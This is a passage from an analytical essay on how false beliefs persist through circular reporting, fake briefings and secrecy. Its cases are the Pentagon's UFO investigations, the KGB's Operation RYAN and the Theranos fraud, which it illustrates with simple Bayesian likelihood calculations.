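By September 2023 AARO had interviewed about 30 people. Some had already spoken to Congress, they recommended others, and AARO sought out the rest because they seemed able to corroborate parts of the same story. According to the main accounts taken together, the government and its contractors had hidden as many as twelve alien craft from Congress since about 1964, and possibly since 1947. One interviewee had heard at third hand that an organisation held all twelve. Others said a company tried to return alien material to the government in about 2010, but a senior CIA official stopped the transfer.

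AARO concluded that none of the interviewees had first-hand knowledge of the programmes they described, having neither worked on them nor been approved to see them. One had access to a real secret programme, but he saw only part of it in his job. Many of the programmes they named existed and were highly secret, but had nothing to do with aliens.

| What an interviewee reported | What AARO found |
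|---|---|
| A senior officer described touching an alien craft | The officer denied it, but had once touched an F-117 stealth fighter and might have mentioned that |
| Scientists at a military base said "aliens" were present at a materials test | A test unit there had a nickname that suggested aliens, and a real test fitted the description |
| An object flew strangely at a military site in the 1990s | The Pentagon was testing a secret platform there at the time, with similar characteristics |
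| An intelligence estimate from 1961 proved that UFOs had crashed | The document was a fake, with the wrong format and no trace in CIA or NSA files |
| The White House commissioned a study of how society would react to news of aliens | A research institute did hold a one-day study, but two former White House officials said the White House had not requested it |
| A named CIA official blocked the return of alien material | The official denied this in a signed statement |

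The matches with real programmes are stronger evidence than the former CIA official's signed denial. An official would probably deny the story whether or not it was true, although lying in a signed statement carries some risk. An ordinary test is unlikely to match a witness's account in place, date and description by chance. But those programmes are still secret, so readers outside the government have to rely on AARO's account of them.

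AARO also had the access that the budget officer and her two colleagues lack. It worked with the offices that oversee special access programmes and their intelligence equivalents, and says that every organisation gave it unrestricted access. It was therefore in much the same position as the trusted person who could look inside all 100 compartments. A believer can still answer that the programme is on no list, or that a company has the craft. AARO questioned executives and senior engineers at the companies that interviewees had named, and they denied on the record that their companies had any such craft.

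In Scientific American's *Here's What I Learned as the U.S. Government's UFO Hunter*, Sean Kirkpatrick, AARO's first director, also argues that over several decades somebody would have briefed the 50 to 100 people at the top of the government on such an important programme. Yet no record shows that any president, or any living leader of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, knew about it. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the programme's managers hide it from presidents as well.

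### A circle of about a dozen people

AARO attributed the belief largely to circular reporting within a group of people who had worked together on UFO projects since at least 2009. It listed eleven of them by number instead of by name. All had repeatedly made the claims in public or in private and had petitioned Congress about UFOs, but none had given AARO any empirical evidence. Other interviewees often cited two of the eleven as their sources, and neither gave AARO a formal signed statement.

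Much of the group had ties to a programme at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, then the majority leader, helped obtain $22 million for research into future aerospace threats. In September 2008 the DIA gave the contract to a company owned by Robert Bigelow, a businessman who supported Reid and had a long-standing interest in UFOs. The company's official task was to study twelve areas of technology, such as propulsion and unconventional materials. According to Scientific American's *What Really Happened at the Pentagon's Once-Hidden UFO Office?*, an opinion article by sceptics, the contract produced 38 technical papers. The company commissioned work on subjects including warp drives and antigravity.

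The company also investigated UFO cases and reports of "shadow figures" and strange creatures at a ranch in Utah that Bigelow owned. The DIA had not asked for this work, though its programme manager supported it. Shortly before the programme ended in 2012, the company proposed debates at universities with friendly reporters and celebrity moderators. The debates would treat alien visits as fact, and the moderators would steer people away from "dead-end discussions" about evidence.

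Kirkpatrick calls the story a "textbook example of circular reporting" and says its main promoters have known one another for decades. Several of them took part in the one-day study of how society would react, which assumed from the start that the hidden programme was real. A member of Congress who heard from three of these people, and then from a staff member briefed by a fourth, could easily think that four independent sources agreed.

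AARO did not publish its interviews or a chart of who had told what to whom. The close ties among the eleven make a common source likely, but outsiders can't trace any claim back to the person who first made it. Most people also can't see the evidence for AARO's own finding of circular reporting.

### Projects that looked like proof

After the DIA's programme ended, its supporters tried to start a successor in the Department of Homeland Security under the code name KONA BLUE. Reid and another senator, Joseph Lieberman, asked the department to approve it and held out the prospect of more money. The proposed programme would investigate UFOs, research the paranormal and copy any alien craft it could obtain. Its supporters had no such craft, but they were convinced that other parts of the government did, and they thought those parts would hand them over to a new programme that answered properly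 to Congress. The proposal got as far as a formal request for a special access programme before the department's leaders rejected it for lack of merit. According to AARO's *UAP Records*, KONA BLUE never received any money or materials, and nothing exists under that name except the proposal.

AARO first heard of KONA BLUE from its interviewees, several of whom described it as a secret compartment that protected the recovery of "non-human biologics". The plan existed only because some people believed in alien remains, but others had come to treat it as evidence for them. Like the blank line in the ministry's budget, its code name and file at Homeland Security looked like things only a real project would leave behind. But believers would have written the proposal whether or not the craft existed, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

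In 2021 officials widened the remit of an intelligence agency's existing controlled access programme to include copying alien technology, although they had no evidence that any existed. AARO identifies six people, again by number, as responsible for the change, and four of them are also among the eleven. It does not explain what persuaded the managers to agree. The programme never recovered anything and was later closed as inactive and without merit. Anyone who glimpsed its new description in those years would have seen alien technology listed in an official secret document, and would have had good reason to be impressed.

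A piece of metal had a similar history. In 1996 somebody posted it to a late-night radio host, claiming it came from a crashed spaceship. A private UFO organisation later acquired it, and in 2019 the US Army agreed to analyse it. Enthusiasts thought its layers might produce antigravity. Another private organisation tried to copy it, to see whether it could be done, at the same site where one of AARO's interviewees claimed to have discussed the transfer of crash material. AARO thinks people almost certainly confused this work with the copying of an alien craft. AARO and a national laboratory tested the metal and found that it was an ordinary manufactured alloy, mostly magnesium with some zinc and bismuth.

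The latest example became public on 20 November 2026, when the Pentagon released a 538-page report that Bigelow's company had written in July 2009. *Giant underground UFO bunker plan revealed in Pentagon docs* (Matthews, 2026) describes the company's plan for a 5,000-square-foot vault at its site in North Las Vegas. The vault would have had concrete walls three feet thick and been buried under 15 to 20 feet of earth, with any visible parts camouflaged. The company hoped to have it ready by early 2010 to store any "exotic material or tissue" it might acquire from companies, private individuals and groups, including some in Brazil. The documents do not establish that it ever acquired any, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon approved the vault or anybody built it.

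A passer-by who saw a buried, camouflaged vault in 2010 would have concluded that it held something important. The plan shows how sure the company was that such material existed somewhere, but it is not evidence that the company was right.

In June 2009, while the company was planning its vault, Reid wrote to the deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, to ask for tighter secrecy around parts of the research, and cited several highly sensitive findings. Lynn refused on the advice of the Pentagon's intelligence chief. That November the DIA's deputy director, Letitia Long, wrote that the agency knew of no report sensitive enough to need extra protection, and the DIA's director and Lynn told Reid that the reports were of limited value to the agency. If Lynn had granted the request, a few dozen unremarkable reports would have been placed in a special access programme, and most officials would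 have known only that Reid thought them too sensitive to share.

### Yankee Blue

*The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* (Schectman and Viswanatha, 2025), published in *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2025, reported that part of the belief had come from the Air Force itself. It drew on interviews with two dozen current and former officials, scientists and contractors, and on thousands of pages of documents and messages. According to the article, for decades certain new commanders of the Air Force's most secret programmes received a sheet of paper during their induction, with a photograph of what looked like a flying saucer and a description of it as an antigravity vehicle. Their superiors told them that they were joining an effort, called Yankee Blue, to copy its technology, and that they must never mention it again.

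The effort described in the briefings did not exist, but many of the officers never found out. One former officer was visibly frightened when he told AARO's investigators about his briefing, because his superiors had warned him that he could be imprisoned or executed for repeating it. Other men told the same story, and some had kept it even from their wives.

The officers had good reason to believe what they heard. Suppose one of them had thought there was a 1% chance that the government had an alien craft. He might have put the chance of getting such a briefing on joining a top-secret programme at 50% if the government had one, and at one in 10,000 if it did not, since his superiors would then have to be lying to him in a formal security briefing. The likelihood ratio is 5,000, so his belief rises from 1% to 98%. If he had known that one new commander in ten received a fake briefing, the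 ratio would have been 5 and his belief would have risen only to about 5%.

He could have learned how common the fakes were by comparing notes with other officers, but he had sworn not to. He could see that his colleagues had been through the same induction, and their silence would have fitted what he had heard. Some officers may even have passed the sheet to their successors believing it was real, though the *Journal* does not report any such case.

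The paper also found deception outside the secret programmes. In the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada, and they went up on the walls. The colonel, by then retired, confessed to Pentagon investigators in 2023. The Air Force was testing stealth aircraft nearby and preferred that anyone who saw one think of aliens.

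In another case, secrecy alone was enough to sustain the belief. Robert Salas was in charge of ten nuclear missiles in Montana one night in 1967 when guards reported a glowing oval over the gate and all ten missiles went offline. According to the *Journal*, Kirkpatrick's team traced this to a test of a device that imitated the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The Air Force could not explain the test to Salas without revealing how vulnerable the missiles might be. Salas had real first-hand evidence but no access to the explanation, and he still believes aliens were involved.

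### Confirmed and unconfirmed parts of the story

The Pentagon confirmed some of the Yankee Blue story on the record and has never confirmed the rest.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AARO found fake classified materials about aliens | Sue Gough, a Pentagon spokeswoman |
| AARO briefed lawmakers and intelligence officials on them | Gough |
| New commanders received a photograph and an oath of silence | The *Journal*'s reporting |
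| The practice deceived hundreds of people | A remark by Kirkpatrick's deputy, whom the *Journal* does not name |
| The defence secretary's office ordered it to stop in spring 2023 | The *Journal*'s reporting; Gough could not confirm it |
| The purpose was hazing, a loyalty test or deliberate deception | Nobody, as investigators had not decided |

The widely repeated number of victims comes from a briefing that the deputy gave Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence. When she asked how extensive the practice had been, the deputy said it involved "hundreds and hundreds of people", who had signed non-disclosure agreements and thought the programme was real. The paper attributes its account of Haines's questions to people familiar with the matter. No published document shows how AARO arrived at the number, or whether it was a count or an estimate.

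John Greenewald, whose website The Black Vault collects government records, has looked for documents behind the story. The Black Vault's *Pentagon denies existence of Yankee Blue memo reported by Wall Street Journal* reports that the defence secretary's office found no copy of the order to stop, and that a separate request for papers from the briefing of Haines produced nothing. The Air Force's investigators had no files on Yankee Blue either. In October 2025 Gough said she could not confirm any department-wide memo, and suggested asking the individual services. In December an appeals official sent the request for the memo back for another search, according to The Black Vault's *Pentagon reopens search for alleged Yankee Blue memo after initial denial*.

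These failed searches are fairly weak evidence against the memo. The office had searched only the division that handles its correspondence. The Air Force's investigators would have no file if somebody else had handled the matter, and a prank that depended on secrecy would leave few records. The searches cast no doubt on the fake materials, which Gough had already acknowledged. But sceptics who cite the *Journal*'s article as the definitive explanation of the whole belief are also relying on evidence they haven't seen.

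### What the critics get right

The first volume of AARO's history contains errors that an ordinary fact-check would have caught. The Debrief's *Pentagon UAP Report Says No Evidence U.S. Has Collected Exotic Technology* lists several. The volume places Reid in New Mexico instead of Nevada, dates the sighting that led to the term "flying saucer" a day early, and gives a made-up name to a well-known Air Force study.

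Its mistake about the findings of that study is more serious. AARO wrote that the study had explained every sighting for which it had enough data. But 33.3% of the sightings that the study rated as excellent in reliability remained unknown, and only 4.2% lacked information. This mistake favours AARO's general view that better data would explain most cases, so it is fair to ask whether its other summaries lean the same way. However, an unexplained sighting is very little evidence that a company has twelve spacecraft.

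The most damaging criticism comes from the *Journal*. AARO had discovered the fake briefings in 2023 but left them out of the history. Gough said this was because the investigation was unfinished. The *Journal* reported that the Air Force, worried about the hazing allegations, had also asked AARO to withhold the finding. AARO told its readers that it had found no authentic non-disclosure agreement about UFOs and no other evidence of threats of death or violence. The word "authentic" might exclude fake agreements from that statement. But if the *Journal* is right, the investigators had by then heard from men whose superiors had threatened them with execution, and the history made these truthful witnesses look like fantasists or liars.

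AARO may also never have questioned some of the 40 people on whom Grusch relied. Kirkpatrick wrote that none of the whistleblowers then in the public eye had come to AARO by the time he left in December 2023, despite invitations. Grusch had taken his complaint to the inspector general of the intelligence agencies instead. The inspector general gave House members a classified briefing in January 2024, and some said afterwards that they had more questions than before.

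Senior politicians took the claims seriously. In July 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on its armed services and intelligence committees, introduced the UAP Disclosure Act. (UAP, for unidentified anomalous phenomena, is the government's term for UFOs.) The bill would have set up an independent board to release records and let the government take possession of any privately held biological evidence of non-human intelligence or recovered technology of unknown origin. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill. The final law kept a collection of records at the National Archives but dropped the board and the power to seize material.

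The bill is some evidence that the craft exist, because both senators had access that the public lacks. But it would have been sensible even if no craft existed, because a board outside the Pentagon could have settled the question in a way that a Pentagon office could not. The bill shows that the senators found the witnesses worth hearing, but not that they had seen a craft. Much of what Congress heard came from people whom AARO places in the circle, or from Grusch, who was repeating what others had told him.

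People can easily overstate what a senator believes. In April 2026 the Sol Foundation, a group that favours disclosure, published a paper stating that several prominent senators had affirmed that UFO whistleblowers could face direct risks to their personal safety. The independent writer Douglas Dean Johnson, who had followed senators' remarks on the subject for years, was surprised and asked Rounds about it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senator Mike Rounds says "NO" to UFO gatekeeper-assassin theories* that Rounds does not believe UFO whistleblowers risk physical harm. Johnson has looked into several stories of murders and threats, including some told by Grusch and others, and has found no substantial evidence for any of them.

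### Whether both explanations can be true

AARO blamed a small group of people who repeat one another's stories, while the *Journal* described hundreds of officers, scattered across the Air Force, whose commanders had lied to them. These explanations differ, but each covers a part of the belief that the other leaves out. Critics object to the difference and say the Pentagon seems to have moved from one explanation to the other.

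The details of the story point to the circle as their source. The Yankee Blue sheet had a photograph and a sentence or two about antigravity, and the *Journal*'s description of it does not include the twelve craft, the company and its dealings with the CIA, or the failed transfer of about 2010. The projects that looked like proof, from KONA BLUE to the widened programme of 2021, also trace back to people whom AARO connects with the circle. An officer who had kept his secret for thirty years would not have contributed to the details or the projects.

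The fake briefings explain some things that the circle does not. They account for sincere and frightened witnesses who apparently had no connection with Bigelow's company, and probably for many of the stories about agreements that carried the death penalty. They also explain how an officer given a Yankee Blue briefing could honestly report first-hand knowledge of an alien programme while AARO could truthfully say that no interviewee had worked on one.

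Each error could also have strengthened the other. An investigator who suspected the circle of repeating itself would rightly look for confirmation outside it. If she then found a retired commander who turned pale and said he could not discuss the matter, she would take this as confirmation. Suppose she starts out 1% confident that the programme exists and meets ten sincere witnesses, each of whom she would be twice as likely to meet if it did. If the witnesses are independent, her confidence should rise to 91%. If five are repeating the circle's story and the other five all saw the same fake sheet, she has only two sources, and her confidence should rise to only 4%. Once she learns that the sheet was fake, its likelihood ratio is 1 and her confidence should be 2%.

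This may have happened to Grusch, but nobody has shown that any of his witnesses received a Yankee Blue briefing. AARO's emphasis on the circle would look badly misplaced if most of them had, but the circle would explain most of what Congress heard if the practice deceived only a few dozen officers.

Neither explanation accounts for how the belief began. In July 1947 the press office of an Army airfield at Roswell, New Mexico, announced the recovery of a "flying disc". The Air Force later identified the debris as part of a balloon from a secret project to listen for Soviet nuclear tests. Stories of recovered craft were circulating by the 1950s, and the *Journal* does not say in which decade the fake briefings began.

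A simple cascade, in which people set aside their own evidence to follow others, explains even less. Most of AARO's interviewees had no private signal about the alien programme to set aside, and the Yankee Blue officers followed the false one they had received. Several officials also rejected what earlier officials had accepted. Lynn refused Reid in 2009, the DIA let the contract end and Homeland Security turned down KONA BLUE. All of them could ask to see the evidence, which officials in a cascade cannot do. Only the 2021 approval looks like copying, and AARO has not published enough about it to tell whether it was.

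The believers' confidence supports the same conclusion. Men who kept a secret from their wives for decades, and advocates who designed a vault for material they did not have, were far more certain than the officials in the radar cascade. Planted evidence can make people this certain in a single morning, and counting repetitions of one story as separate evidence can do so over several years.

### The 2026 files and the missing second volume

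In February 2026 President Trump ordered government agencies to find and release their records on UFOs and extraterrestrial life. The first batch came out on 8 May and the eighth on 20 November. Most of the attention has gone to videos and reports of sightings. Fortune's *Pentagon begins releasing new files on UFOs* (2026) quoted experts warning that people unfamiliar with advanced military technology often misread such videos. CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files* reported the Pentagon's note that many materials in the second batch lack a substantiated chain of custody. Such footage gives little evidence about whether anyone has recovered a craft.

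The documents are more useful here because, together with the letters and memos of 2009, they let outsiders check part of AARO's account. The sixth batch, in September, included documents on the DIA's old programme, according to CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026), and the eighth contained the plan for the vault. The contractor's own report supports AARO's account on one important point, since it describes alien material as something the contractor hoped to acquire.

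AARO has been much slower with its own findings. When the first volume came out in March 2024, the Pentagon promised a second later that year. In June 2025 Gough said the department expected to publish it before the end of 2025, with AARO's findings on "potential pranks and inauthentic materials". In June 2026 the news outlet Public, which is sympathetic to disclosure, reported that the second volume was still unpublished, more than two years past its legal deadline. It had apparently not come out by early December.

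The delay matters because AARO could use the second volume to publish how many officers received the fake briefing, in which years and programmes, and whether any of them were among the 30 people it interviewed. Without that information, nobody outside the government can work out how many of the witnesses who seemed to confirm the circle's story had simply seen the same sheet of paper.

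## Operation RYAN and Theranos

In the early 1980s, the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, suspected that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It ordered its officers abroad to watch for a list of signs, rather than telling them a false story as superiors in the Air Force did with Yankee Blue. No attack was coming, and many of the officers doubted that one was, but for years they sent home reports that seemed to confirm the suspicion.

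A generation later, investors and pharmacy chains paid hundreds of millions of dollars to Theranos, an American company whose blood-testing machine could do very little of what its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed. Holmes went to prison for lying to investors, whereas the Soviet error did not require anyone to lie.

### What Moscow asked for

In May 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, spoke to a closed meeting of KGB officers. Andropov told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and that the KGB and military intelligence would work together to detect it. The operation was called RYAN, from the initials of the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, KGB stations abroad, or residencies, received their first instructions that November.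 Fischer traces part of the Soviet fear of a surprise attack to memories of Hitler's invasion in 1941.

The fullest surviving RYAN instructions are in a telegram that Moscow sent to its London residency in February 1983. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* recounts how Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for British intelligence, smuggled it out of the embassy in his pocket. He and the historian Christopher Andrew later published it in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions*.

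The telegram came with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. According to Unredacted (2014), the blog of a research group that collects declassified documents, officers had to find out where officials might shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. They also had to watch the people who would decide on a nuclear attack and their workplaces. Andrew and Gordievsky reproduced only the first page in Russian, so readers must rely on their translation of the rest, but KGB annual reports and files from other communist countries broadly support their account.

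According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, residencies had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new, which the KGB had never required before. The list of signs also kept growing. At various times Moscow wanted to know about movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings in New York, and about slaughterhouses and post offices in Britain.

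### Reports from officers who did not believe them

None of the London officers who worked on RYAN's political reporting thought an attack was close. The advisory board found that two of them complained to the head of the residency that Moscow had misread the United States. The two officers also suspected that the residency was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

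Moscow had asked for evidence of blood drives because a government expecting war would need blood. The KGB's London residency reported a local campaign for blood donors. Field reports did not usually name their sources, and RYAN reports seldom gave any context, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell that this was ordinary charity work. In March 1984 headquarters praised the London residency's work on RYAN and picked out the blood-donor report as especially interesting.

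The same month, the head of the London residency had an officer use a British newspaper story to report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The report reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format London had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The advisory board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further.

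These reports could all be true, since there really was a blood drive and a missile exercise. The officers left out their opinion that neither meant anything, and Moscow had not asked for it. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he found these war games a waste of time, but that such orders were "no more open to discussion than other orders from above". The officers had the same reason to go along as Omar, the official who repeats Ruth's verdict to protect his reputation. Headquarters noticed when reports were missing and sent reminders, but nobody got into trouble for sending a pointless report.

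Suppose that in an ordinary fortnight a London officer has a 10% chance of finding a match for each of his twenty tasks. He then has an 88% chance of at least one match, so he usually has something to send. Over six months he makes 260 checks and gets about 26 matches. Suppose also that the chance of each match would be 15% if an attack were coming, so that each match has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An analyst in Moscow who initially thought an attack 1% likely, and multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of the 26 matches, would end up more than 99% sure of it.

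But the analyst has ignored the 234 checks that found nothing. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 divided by 0.9, or about 0.94, and together they outweigh the matches. An analyst who counted all 260 checks would put the chance of an attack at about one in 1,700. Residencies had to report even when they had no news, and these reports could have supplied the missing evidence if officers had listed everything they looked for and did not find. But the London residency often skipped its fortnightly report, and the reports it did send were selective.

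### Several services answering the same list

Moscow also asked its allies for help. Andropov travelled to Prague to complain that the Czechoslovak service was not doing enough. The Czechoslovak interior minister then told his country's leaders that an American surprise attack would come sooner or later, and Prague sent its officers a top-priority order to collect the same kinds of information. The head of the KGB's programme later called Czechoslovak reports on the American emergency management agency "priceless". Reports from the Czechoslovak and East German services could look like independent support for the KGB's fears, although both services were searching for signs that Moscow had chosen.

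Headquarters sometimes sent information to the residencies as well. It once told London that a NATO document proposing better communications in a crisis was another significant sign of a coming attack. A sceptic in London could see that his own residency had no good evidence, but he could not tell whether the residencies in Washington or Bonn had sent any, because Moscow addressed each telegram to the head of one residency by name and told him to keep it in a special file.

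The Americans added some misleading evidence. The FBI told the advisory board that American agencies had sometimes given their double agents material that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. American ships and aircraft also operated close to Soviet territory and used deception to get past Soviet warning systems. A blood drive was enough to produce a RYAN report without any of this, but these actions gave frightened analysts stronger evidence to cite.

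The KGB also had a computer model that scored Soviet power against a fixed American score of 100. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items, and some 200 employees kept it up to date. According to the advisory board, KGB experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. In 1984 the model gave a score of 45. The score measured only relative strength, so to treat a low score as a warning of attack, analysts had to assume that the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead, which was the belief RYAN was meant to test.

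### How frightened the Soviet leaders were

The strongest claim about RYAN is that it nearly helped to start a nuclear war. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said that Moscow feared the exercise might hide a real attack and sent urgent telegrams to its residencies on 8 or 9 November. The advisory board reported that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and that some moved nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter. It concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, but that it was hard to judge how worried they were.

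In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) used files from several former communist countries to argue that these leaders never expected an attack. In 1983, he writes, RYAN was still largely a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. Its designers did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the basic decisions about the project had not yet been made.

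Miles also looks at what the leaders did. The alert ended on 9 November, when the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons and would have offered the best cover for an attack. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 November. An East German spy inside NATO reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Andropov had told the East Germans in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

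Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of Miles's witnesses were Soviet officers and officials speaking years later, when few would have wanted to admit to panic over an exercise. The KGB's archives are mostly closed. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) points to a letter of September 1984 in which the KGB's chairman still said that the agency's most important task was not to miss a real threat of nuclear attack. Because the letter was secret, he had no foreign audience to impress. But it shows only the agency's priorities, and the agency could have given priority to a danger it thought unlikely.

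The unfinished computer system does not settle the argument about London, because the cycle there relied on RYAN reports that officers were already sending by hand. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that cables from the programme went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. There is good evidence that headquarters kept asking for signs of an attack and rewarded people who found them, but much weaker evidence that any senior leader expected an attack in November 1983.

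Historians of the scare have also fallen into circular reporting. Miles identifies four published accounts of the near-war that are versions of Gordievsky's recollections, and shows that many later authors rely on them. Nobody has found the November telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who were then at the Washington embassy did not remember it. A dozen books may therefore depend on one witness for the most alarming part of the story. The evidence that RYAN existed is stronger, since other former KGB officers, the agency's annual reports and East German files all confirm it.

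### How the doubts about RYAN got out

Officers in London who thought headquarters was wrong could complain to their superior, and two did. They could not publish the instructions or ask a British defence expert what a blood drive meant without betraying a state secret. Gordievsky gave the material to the British, but this did nothing to correct the belief in Moscow, and at first it did not convince American officials that the Soviet fear was real. Some suspected that the British were using the story to make President Reagan soften his language and delay new missiles. In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

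The advisory board thought that judgement far too confident. It found, for example, that analysts had assumed Soviet units were not on alert when they had no information about them. But the board's report was Top Secret, and the National Security Archive (2015) got it released only after a twelve-year campaign.

The fear faded in Moscow without a public correction. The attack did not come, and Andropov died in February 1984. That August, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told Wolf that the indicators needed revising and that they must keep a clear head about RYAN. In January 1985, the acting head of the London residency raised the subject with a senior colleague in Moscow, who answered with a swear word.

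The reporting lasted much longer. The KGB (1987) noted a security alert at an air base in Turkey and preparations for a NATO exercise in its February 1987 report on signs of a surprise attack. The agency was still compiling such reports in April 1989, and Miles says it closed the programme only in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed. By then the reports were not evidence that anyone expected an attack, although an outsider who saw only the reports might have thought they were.

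### What Theranos told its investors

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. She said its small machine could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In March 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused her and the company of raising more than $700 million through fraud between late 2013 and 2015. According to its complaint, the machine ran only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on the company's published list. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had altered to take small samples.

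The complaint says that Theranos told investors the American military was using its machine in Afghanistan, and that it would take in more than $100 million in 2014. The military had never used the machine there, and revenue that year was little more than $100,000. Holmes settled the case without admitting or denying the accusations. She paid $500,000, gave up voting control of the company and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company.

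Prosecutors then brought criminal charges, and the trial in *United States v. Holmes* in late 2021 showed in detail what several investors had known when they invested. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, adds more in his book *Bad Blood* (2018).

| Investor | Sum | Main checks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walgreens, a pharmacy chain | $140 million | Scientists at Johns Hopkins University reviewed test data | The data came from Theranos, and they had no machine to test |
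| Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund | $96 million | Questions to Theranos executives, and a fund manager's own blood test | Staff took his blood with a needle in the arm, and the fund still invested |
| The DeVos family | About $100 million | A visit to headquarters and a finger-prick test | Theranos ran the demonstration |
| Daniel Mosley, a lawyer | $6 million | A binder of documents | Theranos had supplied all of it |
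| Rupert Murdoch, the media owner | Over $120 million | A call to the head of the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital | The hospital was only about to start working with Theranos |

These five invested about $460 million without an independent test of the machine. The visits could also mislead. The SEC said that employees would put a visitor's blood in a Theranos machine, but that the company often tested it on other manufacturers' equipment.

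### Borrowed confidence

The binder Theranos gave potential investors contained reports on its technology that carried the logos of drug companies, including Pfizer's. Mosley told Henry Kissinger, his client and a Theranos director, that the Pfizer report was the most extensive evidence he had received about the technology, but Theranos had written it. A Pfizer scientist had assessed the company in 2008 and advised against working with it, complaining of evasive answers. Holmes admitted at the trial that she had added the logos herself, and said she wished she had done it differently.

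The board also impressed investors. Besides Kissinger, it included another former secretary of state, George Shultz, a former defence secretary, William Perry, and the retired general James Mattis. Few of the directors had any medical training, and none had expertise in blood-testing machines. Mattis testified that he had learned about the technology from Holmes, and that he had never heard of the military using it in the field. An investor might reasonably have assumed that a general on the board would know whether the army was using the product, as Mattis did, but nobody asked him.

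The partners and the press reassured people in the same way. Walgreens opened Theranos centres in its shops, which suggested that a large company had checked the technology. According to Carreyrou, Walgreens had hired a laboratory consultant who became suspicious when Theranos would not let him see its laboratory, but executives worried that a rival chain would get the deal if they hesitated. *Fortune* put Holmes on its cover in June 2014 after interviewing her at length, and Theranos used the article to win over investors. The head of the DeVos family's investment office sent the article to colleagues with an enthusiastic account of meeting her. Mosley introduced Theranos to other wealthy people, and the Walton family, heirs to the Walmart fortune, eventually invested about $150 million.

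Suppose an investor in 2014 thought Theranos's claims had a 5% chance of being true. He then learned of the board, the Walgreens deal, the Pfizer report and the magazine cover, and judged each three times as likely if the claims were true as if they were false. If he treated the four as independent, his estimate would rise to 81%. But all four depended mainly on what Holmes had told people. If he counted them as a single piece of evidence with the same 3-to-1 ratio, his estimate would rise only to 14%.

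He could have found better evidence by paying for a blood test at Walgreens. Suppose staff would use a needle on one customer in ten if the claims were true, and on half if they were false. An investor who was 81% confident in the claims and then got the needle should have become only 46% confident. The hedge fund manager had this kind of private signal and his fund still went ahead, as Lena did despite her bad test of the radar. But the first decisions in the radar example reflected honest evidence, whereas in the Theranos case the people whose judgement he was relying on had got their evidence from the company.

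### Trade secrets as a reason not to look

Investors accepted these limits partly because a company with a real invention would also have kept it from competitors. Holmes testified that Theranos had not told Walgreens about the altered machines because its lawyers considered the alterations a trade secret. This reasoning had some basis, since Theranos had devised the alterations itself, but they were also what Walgreens most needed to know about. Staff diluted the tiny samples to get enough liquid for the machines, which could make the results less accurate.

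Some investors worried that they would be excluded if they asked too many questions. Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment for the DeVos family, testified that they had been careful not to upset Holmes because she might not have let them invest. They did not hire an outside scientist or call Walgreens. Peterson understood that Holmes was choosing only a few families, so a family that asked hard questions risked losing its place to one that did not.

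Theranos applied the same rules to its own staff. Carreyrou reports that in the company's early years, Holmes discouraged the engineers who built the machine from talking to the chemists who developed its tests, so that only she had the whole picture. Later, the company kept its own devices in one laboratory and the commercial machines in another. When a government inspector visited in late 2013, staff showed them the commercial machines, and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, told employees not to enter or leave the other laboratory during the visit.

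Employees who saw the results had strong evidence that the tests were unreliable. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, asked Holmes to delay the 2013 launch because the tests were not ready. Erika Cheung, a laboratory worker, testified that the devices often failed their quality checks and that staff deleted outlying readings. Doctors who doubted a patient's result could not see this evidence, and neither could investors.

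Tyler Shultz, another young employee, took his concerns to his grandfather, the director George Shultz, who trusted Holmes instead. George Shultz had heard contrary evidence from someone who had worked with the devices, but he weighed it against the word of a founder he admired and the apparent confidence of other experts.

### The deceiver's part

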